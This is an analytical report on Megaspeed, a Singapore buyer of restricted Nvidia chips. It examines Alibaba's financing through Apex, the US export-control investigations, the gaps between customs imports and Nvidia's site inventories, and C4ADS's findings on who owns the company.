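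In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California, Aivres and RiCloud AI, have Chinese owners. RiCloud belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings of Shenzhen and also has a preferred partnership with Nvidia, according to Kommersant. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation.

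Aivres exported the June consignment, so it had the most direct duty under the headquarters test to check whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Aivres had a Chinese parent itself, and what checks it made, if any, are not public. Nvidia's own sale took place inside the United States, but Nvidia would still have been at fault if it knew that Aivres was about to break the rules.

Inspur and Aivres did not respond to questions from The New York Times in 2025 or Reuters in 2026. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2026 that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

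### Alibaba pays in advance

The source of Megaspeed's money was still unclear when The New York Times published its investigation in October 2025. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba. Culper was the first to argue that Alibaba had also financed the chips, in a report that Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* dates to 13 May 2026.

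Culper is a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so it had a reason to present the evidence in the worst light. Some of its claims rest on a single unnamed source. The financing claim is better supported, because Culper took its main figures from company filings in Singapore and Malaysia. The Straits Times, Bloomberg and Reuters have since reported similar facts from corporate and internal records.

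The payments came from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary that Alibaba set up in Singapore in July 2023. Apex's immediate parent is a Cayman company called Cloud Intelligence and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Its registered office is in a building that Alibaba leases. Culper calls the companies in this chain "apparent shell companies", though Apex's ownership, at least, is easy to trace.

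In January 2024, two months after Megaspeed's last change of owner, Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, based on corporate records, that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June. Speedmatrix pledged assets to Apex under an agreement of the same date. Imports of Nvidia chips began within a week of 18 June, and the Aivres consignment left Los Angeles nine days after that date. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, $474 million would buy about 1,900 H100 servers.

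Culper found that Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later, and that $2.9 billion of this was "refundable deposits received". Megaspeed had passed almost exactly the same amount on to its subsidiaries, which owed it $2.9 billion. Apex's accounts fit this pattern, since on 31 March 2025 it had made more than $4.1 billion in advance payments and owed Alibaba $4.2 billion in loans.

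The money therefore probably went from Alibaba to Apex as a loan, from Apex to Megaspeed as a deposit, from Megaspeed to Speedmatrix as an internal advance, and from Speedmatrix to Aivres as payment for servers. The second step is the least certain, because Megaspeed did not name the payer of the $2.9 billion in its accounts, and Reuters reported that Apex also made advance payments to other companies. Apex is still by far the most likely payer, because it had a contract with Megaspeed and had paid out enough money to cover that amount.

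Some accounts describe Apex's payment as a loan. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it worked as a deposit, which they said is standard for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and wait for a guaranteed customer before buying any. "Deposit" is a fair description of the June 2024 payment, but the two descriptions overlap, since a refundable deposit is a debt until the company that took it has delivered.

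Alibaba may have helped Megaspeed raise money elsewhere too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, reports that two people told The New York Times that Alibaba would commit to being a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed, which then used the commitment to raise money for chips. In 2023 Alice Huang pitched the business to investors in Shanghai with her husband, Kang Wei, presumably the Kang Wei who founded Hexi Investment. Two attendees told the newspaper that the couple boasted of her relationship with Jensen Huang.

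Megaspeed's share register does not show any investment by those investors. The parent company probably did not receive large investments, because deposits made up all but about $100 million of its balance sheet at the end of 2024. Its subsidiaries could have raised more separately. Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, The Information first reported, so Megaspeed's main customer knew its future head before she acquired the company.

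### The internal records

On 1 December 2026, Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed documents listing 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) includes Reuters' list of the largest. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits from Apex, one of $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and one of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both entries amended an agreement that runs until March 2028. The main Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), calls the second entry an order rather than a deposit.

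The largest hardware purchase was Speedmatrix's $804 million order from Aivres in July 2025 for 249 GB300 modules. Another $136 million went on additional components for them. Speedmatrix also ordered thousands of H100 and H200 servers from Aivres, for about $1.6 billion in all.

Reuters could not establish which transactions were completed, but customs data suggest that the $804 million order was. If each module is Nvidia's standard rack of 72 chips, Speedmatrix ordered 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The 17,544 GB300 chips that reached Malaysia that November had a unit price within $20 of that, so they were very probably 98% of the July order. Nvidia says it had banned sales to Megaspeed the month before Speedmatrix placed the order.

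Apex's deposits both come to about $3.45 million per system. Aivres charged Speedmatrix $3.23 million for each GB300 module, or $3.78 million with the additional components. The systems may not be the same model, but Apex seems to have put down roughly the full price of the hardware. Apex therefore carried nearly all of Megaspeed's risk, and Megaspeed needed very little capital of its own.

The $13.3 billion covers agreements of every kind listed in the internal documents, including deposits, loans, amendments to earlier contracts and some $340 million of deals between Megaspeed's own companies. It also includes data-centre leases, such as an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity from a unit of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, and deals that may never have gone ahead. The $4.6 billion comes from customs data, which count only goods that crossed a border. It would therefore be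 wrong to add the two figures, or to conclude from the $8.7 billion difference that chips are missing from the customs records.

The internal total of $13.3 billion can also count the same machines more than once. For example, Speedmatrix agreed to buy 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres for $547 million, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. If these are the same machines, as the matching quantities suggest, they add $992 million to the total but only $547 million to the value of imports.

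| Figure | First published by | What it counts | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | The New York Times, October 2025 | Restricted Nvidia goods shipped to Speedmatrix | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| At least $4.6 billion | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 |
| $4.6 billion | Culper, May 2026 | Speedmatrix's imports | December 2024 to January 2026 |
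| $2.9 billion | Culper, May 2026 | Refundable deposits on Megaspeed's balance sheet | End of 2024 |
| $4.1 billion | Culper, May 2026 | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies | 31 March 2025 |
| $13.3 billion | Reuters, December 2026 | 110 contract approvals of all kinds, some of them overlapping | 2024 and 2025 |

Megaspeed held $2.9 billion in customer deposits at the end of 2024, and another $3.6 billion from Apex in March would have brought the total to $6.5 billion. But by the end of March, Apex had paid only about $4.1 billion in advance to all its suppliers combined. Unless another customer had provided much of the $2.9 billion, either part of the $3.6 billion replaced earlier deposits or Apex had not yet paid all of it.

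### Who used the computing power

The documents that Reuters reviewed do not name the end users or show hardware reaching China. Other evidence points to Alibaba as the main end user. Five people told The New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL-built data centre in Johor, and that Alibaba and its customers could use them remotely. Megaspeed's human resources manager had already told the newspaper that most of the company's clients were Chinese.

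Renting chips to Alibaba in this way was generally lawful. But in November 2026, The New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou with strong ties to China's military. Researchers there have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. The lab's director, Wang Jian, built Alibaba's cloud business and was once the company's chief technology officer. Alibaba called the report groundless and denied doing any military work.

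The newspaper said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips had been used for the laboratory. Alibaba's co-founding of the laboratory connects the two, but it doesn't show what Alibaba did with computers in Malaysia. Customs records don't show remote use either, so the best evidence would be Alibaba's own logs of which customers used the machines.

### Does Alibaba control Megaspeed?

Alibaba appears to have paid for most of the hardware, and it was Megaspeed's main customer. That gives it considerable power over a company with very little money of its own. By the end of 2024, Megaspeed owed $2.9 billion in refundable deposits, and its subsidiaries had been spending the money on servers. If Apex could demand its deposits back at any time, it could bankrupt Megaspeed.

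The contract is not public, so we don't know when Apex may reclaim its deposits, but Megaspeed did approve one deposit refund of $50 million. A right to refunds only if Megaspeed failed to deliver would be ordinary protection for Apex, but a right to refunds for any reason would give it something close to control over Megaspeed.

Published descriptions of Speedmatrix's pledge differ. The Straits Times obtained Malaysian records that list specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. The records also show that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. Culper wrote that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral.

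There may have been more than one pledge. If a debtor defaults, a creditor with a claim on its equipment can seize the machines, while a creditor with a claim on its shares can take over the company. A claim on the shares would therefore let Apex turn Speedmatrix, which holds the chips, into an Alibaba subsidiary, but Megaspeed remains the owner until that happens.

None of this amounts to running the company. There is no public evidence that Alibaba chooses Megaspeed's directors, signs its contracts or approves its purchases. Under international accounting standards, a supplier's dependence on its main customer does not, without other rights, give the customer power over it. Big customers often pay deposits and creditors often take security, and neither is normally treated as ownership of the business.

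Megaspeed also took on commitments that last longer than Alibaba's. The YTL lease runs for seven years and required a $300 million bank guarantee, while Apex's agreement ends in March 2028. An independent company might accept that risk hoping to find other customers, and a company acting for Alibaba might accept it if Alibaba had privately promised to renew. A bank is unlikely to have relied on Megaspeed's own capital, so whoever arranged the guarantee probably knows which explanation is correct.

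Culper's only testimony about who gives the orders at Megaspeed points to Alice Huang rather than Alibaba. Months after the date Megaspeed says she left, an unnamed employee told Culper that Huang was "actually still our boss". This deserves little weight because it comes from one anonymous source in a short seller's report. But if it is true, Alibaba may have been a very powerful customer of a company that Huang controlled.

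Alibaba told The Straits Times that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" and that it would use all legal avenues to defend itself. The denial about diversion could be true even if Alibaba controls Megaspeed. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Neither company responded when Reuters asked about the internal records.

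On this evidence, Alibaba could probably have stopped Megaspeed from doing anything Alibaba strongly disliked with the chips it had financed. That power falls short of control and is a weak basis for calling Alibaba the ultimate parent. The January 2024 service agreement could change this assessment, particularly if it lets Apex choose the hardware or forbids Megaspeed from renting that hardware to anyone else.

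The US government may not need to prove control of Megaspeed. The 2023 rule applied to chips "for" a company headquartered in China, and The New York Times noted that serving Chinese customers from Malaysia can be unlawful if done on a Chinese company's behalf. Apex reserved a stated number of systems, paid a deposit of roughly their full price and contracted to use them until 2028. The US government could argue that such systems were bought for Alibaba, regardless of who owned Megaspeed. Megaspeed could answer that it owned the machines, kept them in Malaysia and was allowed under the rules to rent them out.

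## September 2024 to April 2026: inspections, press investigations and Nvidia's answer

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, the year its chips started to arrive. By April 2026, two news organisations had also investigated the company, a senator had questioned its ownership, and the landlord of its largest data centre had replaced it with another tenant. Nobody had published proof that any of its chips had reached China.

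Nvidia repeatedly said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its chips were where they should be. The claim about shareholders matches the public register but does not establish who controls the company. Nvidia has not published the counts outsiders would need to check the claim about the chips.

### Boxes in Johor

In September 2024, a BIS official visited a data centre that Megaspeed was using at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor, Malaysia, because BIS was suspicious about how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that officials were concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in boxes. A smuggler can show boxed chips to an inspector and ship them on afterwards. The same people said US officials raised their concerns with Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian governments. The US officials suspected that some chips had gone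 to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

Unopened boxes were weak evidence at that stage, because the first servers had arrived only in late June. Speedmatrix bought a billion dollars' worth over three months, which would have been about 4,000 servers, and a new company could easily have fallen behind in installing them. A second visit a few months later would have shown whether the boxes had been opened, left alone or taken away, but it is not publicly known whether BIS went back.

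The US government gave its own account in November 2026, in a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. It covers the start of the investigation and several later steps but not the Sedenak visit. Press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials, also describe Nvidia's contacts with the investigators. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) summarises them.

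| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits Sedenak, and officials are concerned about boxed equipment | Three unnamed people |
| After the visit | US officials tell Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia about their concerns | The same three people |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
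| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out a check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| 2025 | Commerce investigators receive an order to clear all contact with Nvidia through a political appointee | Press reports |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators | Press reports |

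The two departments did not say what the agents found in June 2025 or which premises they checked. Since Singaporean officers took part, the agents probably went to the Singapore office, but the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. If so, the agents conducted an interview without counting the chips.

The departments described Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. This is the best official evidence that she kept running the business after the November 2023 sale, though it does not show that she still owned any of it.

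Nvidia's dealings with the investigators are hard to interpret. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Some weeks later, the investigators were told to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They were separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. In August, Teter emailed the investigators that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. Nvidia says Teter got in touch to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. A Commerce official said Kessler told the investigators to handle the case by the book.

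Stanciuc (2026) relayed the story under the headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, which suggests that the lawyer's intervention caused the halt. YAC News points out that the order of events does not establish this. There is another explanation, since the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its investigation and then took over the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of this account comes from unnamed officials and that no charges or court filings are public.

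### The New York Times investigation and Senator Cotton's letter

The investigation became public in October 2025, when The New York Times published the results of its own. Its reporters had visited sites in four countries, interviewed more than 30 people and reviewed shipping records, business registrations, photographs and videos.

The newspaper based its findings about Megaspeed's purchases, main supplier and registered owner on documents, and its reporters saw the company's nearly empty offices. Its account of the US inquiry, including the boxes at Sedenak, came from anonymous sources. More than half a dozen people, including current and former officials, said Commerce was examining whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. Two people said officials were also looking at whether it had sent chips to China. The government has since confirmed the inquiry but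 not the sources' account of the boxes.

Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed had raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership and its possible ties to blacklisted companies. He thought these flags should have made Nvidia's executives question whether to let Megaspeed have the chips. Nvidia officials said there had been no red flags. A person close to Nvidia's compliance division said Nvidia had determined that Megaspeed was Singaporean and believed it was a newcomer that would compete with American cloud companies.

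The newspaper also noticed that deliveries of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. According to the joint statement, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list in June. In its published comments that autumn and winter, Nvidia defended Megaspeed but did not mention the list.

Nvidia's suspension of sales did not stop the chips, since Speedmatrix placed its $804 million order with Aivres, a server maker, in July. Nvidia could truthfully say it had received no new orders from Megaspeed while Aivres was taking them. It could also reasonably say that suspending sales during a government inquiry is a precaution, not an admission that anything is wrong.

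Four days after the article appeared online, Senator Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking the department to investigate Megaspeed, including its ownership, its affiliations and any ties to American chip companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). The department had been investigating the company since the previous year, and its agents had interviewed Alice Huang four months before the letter.

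Cotton's letter relied on The New York Times for the facts about Megaspeed but in places went further than the newspaper had. He described the case as one of "diversion of American advanced chips to China", which the newspaper had presented only as a suspicion. He also called 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, a Chinese government-owned company, whereas the newspaper had reported that government bodies were among its owners. The letter matters mainly because it put the question of Megaspeed's ownership on the public record in Washington, since it adds no independent evidence about who owns the company.

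### Bloomberg compares imports with inventories

In December 2025, Bloomberg tried to check whether the chips were where Nvidia said they were. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) gives the fullest readable summary. Bloomberg compared the 136,000 chips in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records with what Nvidia's staff had seen on visits to Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia had shared details of those inventories with US officials. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's description of the sites differed from Megaspeed's public and private accounts.

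Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* reproduces Bloomberg's summary that Megaspeed imported "tens of thousands more chips" than Nvidia saw in the data centres. Most of the difference seems to be in Blackwell chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 of these, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand.

About 17,500 of the Blackwells reached Malaysia in November, quite possibly after Nvidia's visits. Excluding those, Megaspeed should have had at least 50,000 Blackwells, so there were probably 45,000 or more that Nvidia's teams did not see in data centres. That is close to the 50,000 chips that Epoch AI later included in its list of alleged diversions.

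An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected warehouses separate from the data centres and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the warehouses held enough chips to explain the gap. Confirming that they did would have answered most of Bloomberg's story, and it is not clear why Nvidia did not do so if it could.

Megaspeed had a good reason to have a stockpile. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement had been due to start on 15 May 2025, and a company that hurries to buy chips before a deadline can end up with more than it has room to install. Cryptopolitan writes that Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date. This is hard to reconcile with the billion dollars' worth it had already bought in 2024, so the statement may apply only to Blackwells.

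But the stockpile explanation becomes less plausible as time passes. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months when Bloomberg published. At Megaspeed's average import price, 45,000 chips would have cost $1.5 billion, and Alibaba had already paid large deposits. Megaspeed would have wanted to get the chips running quickly, though late data centres could have delayed this.

The customs figures could also be too high. If Megaspeed brought chips into Malaysia and later moved some to Indonesia, both countries would have recorded them as imports. It is unclear whether Bloomberg's reporters or their data supplier removed such duplicates. Customs forms may also give the model and value of equipment but not the number of chips inside, so someone would have to estimate it. Errors like these could plausibly account for thousands of chips, but an error of 45,000 would be a third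 of the total.

Nvidia's count of the chips in data centres covers only the sites that its staff visited, and Bloomberg's reporters did not count the chips themselves. Megaspeed may have had chips at other sites. In a 2024 investor presentation, it boasted of a large cluster of Nvidia chips in "a specific area" that it did not name, and Bloomberg's reporters looked for a connection with a data centre in Shanghai.

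Bloomberg reported no clear evidence that chips had gone to China illegally, according to Thairath. Malaysia's trade ministry also said it had seen no clear evidence of violations and would welcome credible information. The comparison shows that Nvidia's account was incomplete. A large diversion of chips would explain the gap, but so would a full warehouse of chips or a site Nvidia had not visited.

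### Nvidia's case and Megaspeed's denial

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that the company's compliance team had found Megaspeed to be "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", with no shareholders from China. On that view, Nvidia's partners needed no licence to supply Megaspeed.

Nvidia also relies on its staff's visits to Megaspeed's facilities. Rizzo said there had been several, most recently in the week the newspaper published its article. He said the staff found no evidence of diversion and saw "a small commercial cloud" of a kind that exists all over the world and is allowed under the export rules. In mid-November, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were in the right places. In mid-December, it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again.

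Nvidia also defended the sales as good policy. In a statement in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025), it said that the rules deliberately allow companies to build and run clouds outside the restricted countries. It argued that winning that business would decide the AI race and bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. It added that export controls had already handed China's market to foreign competitors and that America must not lose the rest of Asia. These arguments concern what the rules should allow and have no bearing on whether Megaspeed followed them.

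At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Jensen Huang said that customers knew the rules and that a Grace Blackwell system would be hard to smuggle because it weighs nearly two tons, according to 3DTested's *There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion*. US officials had already told Nvidia about their concerns over Megaspeed by then, according to The New York Times' sources. The system's total weight also matters less if smugglers can take it apart.

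Megaspeed told reporters that it was a Singapore company that complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and referred Bloomberg's further questions to Nvidia. After Bloomberg published, Megaspeed denied any part in illegal deliveries and said the article could cause misunderstandings. It has not published an inventory or explained who ultimately controls it. In November 2026, it said it had cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). EconoTimes reported that US authorities had not established any violation by 1 December 2026.

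### What a check of shareholders can establish

Judging by the register alone, Nvidia's statement about ownership is well supported. If "China shareholders" means Chinese citizens or companies, neither Swiftdata nor Tan Yong Pong counts as one.

The statement is less clearly true if the phrase covers people who live in China, as Tan may. Nvidia has not said which meaning it intended. The distinction might not change whether Megaspeed's suppliers needed a licence, but it would matter a lot in working out who was giving the orders and from where.

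The weakest part of Nvidia's statement is the word "operated". No public evidence suggests that Swiftdata has ever operated a data centre, and the US government identified Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Nvidia could not have learned who ran the business from a shareholder register.

So Nvidia's statement about shareholders could be correct even if somebody else controlled Megaspeed through a nominee agreement with Tan, through Huang's management or through Alibaba's deposits. None of these arrangements would put a Chinese name on the register. The statement is also compatible with C4ADS's suggestion that the beneficial owners may have ties to China.

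A supplier can turn down a sale without proof that the buyer is using a nominee. Nvidia can ask a company with $5.7 million in cash where the next billion dollars will come from, and refuse to supply it until the answer makes sense. It would be unfair to expect Nvidia to uncover a well-hidden nominee, since it has no power to search bank accounts or question people under oath. But it had more information than the company register provided, because its sales staff had introduced Huang to Alibaba in 2022. It is not public whether Nvidia's compliance team knew about that introduction or asked about Megaspeed's funding.

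Nvidia's indirect sales made checking harder. It supplies chips to server makers, which sell complete machines directly or through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Fortune also cites a report that Nvidia had asked two server makers, Dell and Super Micro, to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. It is not known whether Nvidia asked Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier, to do the same.

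### What a site visit can establish

A visit can be good evidence about diversion if the inspectors do it properly. Every server has a serial number, and the seller knows which ones it shipped. Suppose 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, and an inspector asked to see ten chips picked at random from the shipping records. The chance that all ten would be there is about 1%, so even a short visit would very probably reveal that chips were missing.

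But if the inspector picks machines from the racks in a data centre, the check cannot detect diversion, however many machines it covers, because any missing ones are not in the building. The value of Nvidia's inspections therefore depends on whether its teams started from the list of chips that its partners had shipped or from the equipment that Megaspeed showed them.

Nvidia appears to have used the shipping list. It said in November that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were in the right places, which it could know only by comparing the list with the chips it found. But it has not described its method or published its totals. Its claim in December, that it had identified "substantially" all the products, was weaker. If "substantially" meant 95%, the remaining 6,800 chips would have been worth about $230 million. The change may have an innocent cause, for example that Nvidia's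 teams had not yet seen the large delivery in November.

Rizzo's description of Megaspeed as a "small" cloud is also awkward for Nvidia, given how much Megaspeed had imported. He may have meant that it was small next to Amazon or Microsoft. If he meant that Nvidia's staff had seen a modest operation, he was describing the same gap between Megaspeed's imports and what the staff saw that Bloomberg reported two months later.

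Even an accurate count of chips goes out of date if the chips are later moved. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. If that account is right, chips in a working rack are only somewhat less likely to be smuggled than chips in a box. Regular visits at unpredictable times would make this kind of smuggling riskier, and Nvidia promised further spot checks.

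Nvidia cited its inspections in reply to questions about Megaspeed's ownership. The inspections were evidence about whether the chips had moved, but no site visit could have established who owned the company or who was using its chips over the internet.

### Bridge Data Centres replaces its tenant

In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns, told its lenders in a memo that Megaspeed was no longer a tenant at its Malaysian site. People familiar with the memo described it to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Bridge had set aside 68.4 megawatts of capacity for Megaspeed and gave all of it to Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company. The site had been Megaspeed's largest by far, and Nvidia's staff had seen vast quantities of servers there the previous autumn.

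The capacity figure allows a rough check on Bloomberg's earlier comparison. Blocks and Files' *VAST Data storage to star in Taiwan AI Factory* (2025) describes a planned data centre where 7,000 Blackwell chips will draw 16 megawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including surrounding equipment. At that rate, the Bridge site could have run about 30,000 Blackwells. Megaspeed had also agreed to lease 96 megawatts from YTL, which would bring the total to about 164 megawatts.

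Before the November delivery, Megaspeed had imported about 118,000 chips, of which at least 50,000 were Blackwells. If each older chip needed only half as much power as a Blackwell, running all 118,000 would have taken roughly 190 megawatts. Smaller sites in Indonesia or elsewhere might have covered the shortfall of about 26 megawatts. But if Bridge was by far the largest site in the autumn of 2025, Megaspeed cannot yet have been using most of the YTL capacity. The estimate is crude and doesn't show where the chips were, but it supports Bloomberg's finding that many were not running in the known data centres.

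Bridge did not give its lenders a reason for the change, and Bridge, Bain and Zenlayer would not comment. Bridge had good commercial reasons to drop a tenant under US investigation, whatever it thought of the allegations. The memo went to banks that had recently lent Bridge $2.8 billion, and around the same time Bridge began asking for billions more. Such loans depend on steady rent, which a tenant might stop paying if the US government blacklisted it.

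Bain was also considering selling part of Bridge, and Bloomberg's *Bain Is Said to Tap Citi, JPMorgan for Bridge Data Centres Deal* (2026) reported that it had hired Citigroup and JPMorgan to help with a review. By April, it was looking to sell at least 40% of its stake at a $5 billion valuation, according to a Reuters report cited in w.media's *Bain Capital seeks to sell Bridge Data Centres* (2026), though Bridge called the claims speculative. Prospective buyers would have asked about Megaspeed, so the decision is good evidence that the investigation had made Megaspeed a liability, but not that Bridge had discovered anything about Megaspeed's owners or chips.

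The change of tenant also made Nvidia's earlier inspections less useful. Megaspeed may have moved its servers to another site, stored them or sold them. Zenlayer may also have taken them over with the space, in which case they might never have left the building. Nvidia would not say whether it knew about the change or had been back to the site in recent months. Megaspeed did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment and did not announce a "comprehensive census" of its chips until seven months later.

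## September 2026: what C4ADS reported about the ownership

On 9 September 2026, C4ADS published *Covert Compute*, a report by its analyst Mishel Kondi on how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. One of the report's three parts examines who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS concluded that the company has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" who "may have ties" to China.

This section is based on the report's published summary, which does not name any of Megaspeed's owners, give shareholdings or explain what the ties are. The summary also does not mention Tan Yong Pong, Alice Huang or 7Road, whose links to Megaspeed come from company filings and press reports.

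### The records C4ADS used

C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. It had already used the first two when it helped The New York Times with an August 2024 article on banned chips in China. For that article, it reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, some of them on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

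Kondi specialises in supply chains that link China to illicit activity, including chip smuggling, according to C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), an earlier Kondi report on data centres and surveillance in the Uyghur region. The university and trade-route findings in *Covert Compute* therefore come from an experienced team using a familiar method.

### Chips in universities and on trade routes

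C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). The chips were small items in contracts worth millions of dollars, which makes them hard for US regulators to spot. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

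C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from the same investigation, reports, for example, that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100 chips. The supplier, a subsidiary of the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

Another example is a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800 chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, which the university had not yet awarded. If C4ADS included those 12 in its total of 56 chips, more than a fifth of the total had not been bought.

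Some of the restricted chips may have entered China legally. Nvidia could sell the A100 there until the 2022 export controls, and the A800 until BIS tightened those controls a year later, so a Chinese dealer offering either chip in 2025 might have been selling old stock. The contracts show that institutions with defence ties could still find restricted chips, but not how each chip entered the country. Tom's Hardware had already reported a similar finding, that Chinese universities doing military research acquired Super Micro servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026.

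The trade data are better evidence of diversion. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly more than Megaspeed paid for one H100 server with eight chips. At around that price, the 50 shipments would have carried perhaps 400 or 500 chips.

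C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips", because it counted only chips named in the documents. Smugglers have good reason to keep chip names off their paperwork. In one scheme that Tom's Hardware described, they moved the serial numbers from real servers to dummy ones, then shipped the real servers to China under false documents. A search of trade records for Nvidia's product names could easily miss a shipment like that.

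Court cases also suggest that the true volume is far larger. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. The chips in that case are worth almost 190 times as much as C4ADS's 50 shipments.

### Why the Megaspeed finding is different

Unlike its evidence on the 50 shipments, C4ADS's Megaspeed finding does not identify any goods that crossed borders. C4ADS does not claim in the summary that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China, and it does not connect any of the shipments with Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

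The 50 shipments could not explain the tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia's staff did not see in Megaspeed's data centres. Some of the shipments went through Malaysia, where Megaspeed sent much of its hardware, but even if Megaspeed had been behind all 50, they would amount to only 0.3% of its reported imports.

| Part of the report | What C4ADS found | Value | Evidence that chips reached China |
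|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | At least 56 restricted chips in procurement records | $1.7 million | The buyers are in China, though some chips may have arrived legally |
| Trade routes | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million | Trade data on shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Megaspeed | Several beneficial owners who may have ties to China | $4.6 billion in imports, a figure from the press | None |

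C4ADS nevertheless lists all three as pathways through which restricted chips "likely reach Chinese end users". For Megaspeed, this can be true even if no chips leave Malaysia, because a company in Hangzhou can be the end user of a server in Johor. But that depends on who rents the servers, which an ownership chart doesn't show.

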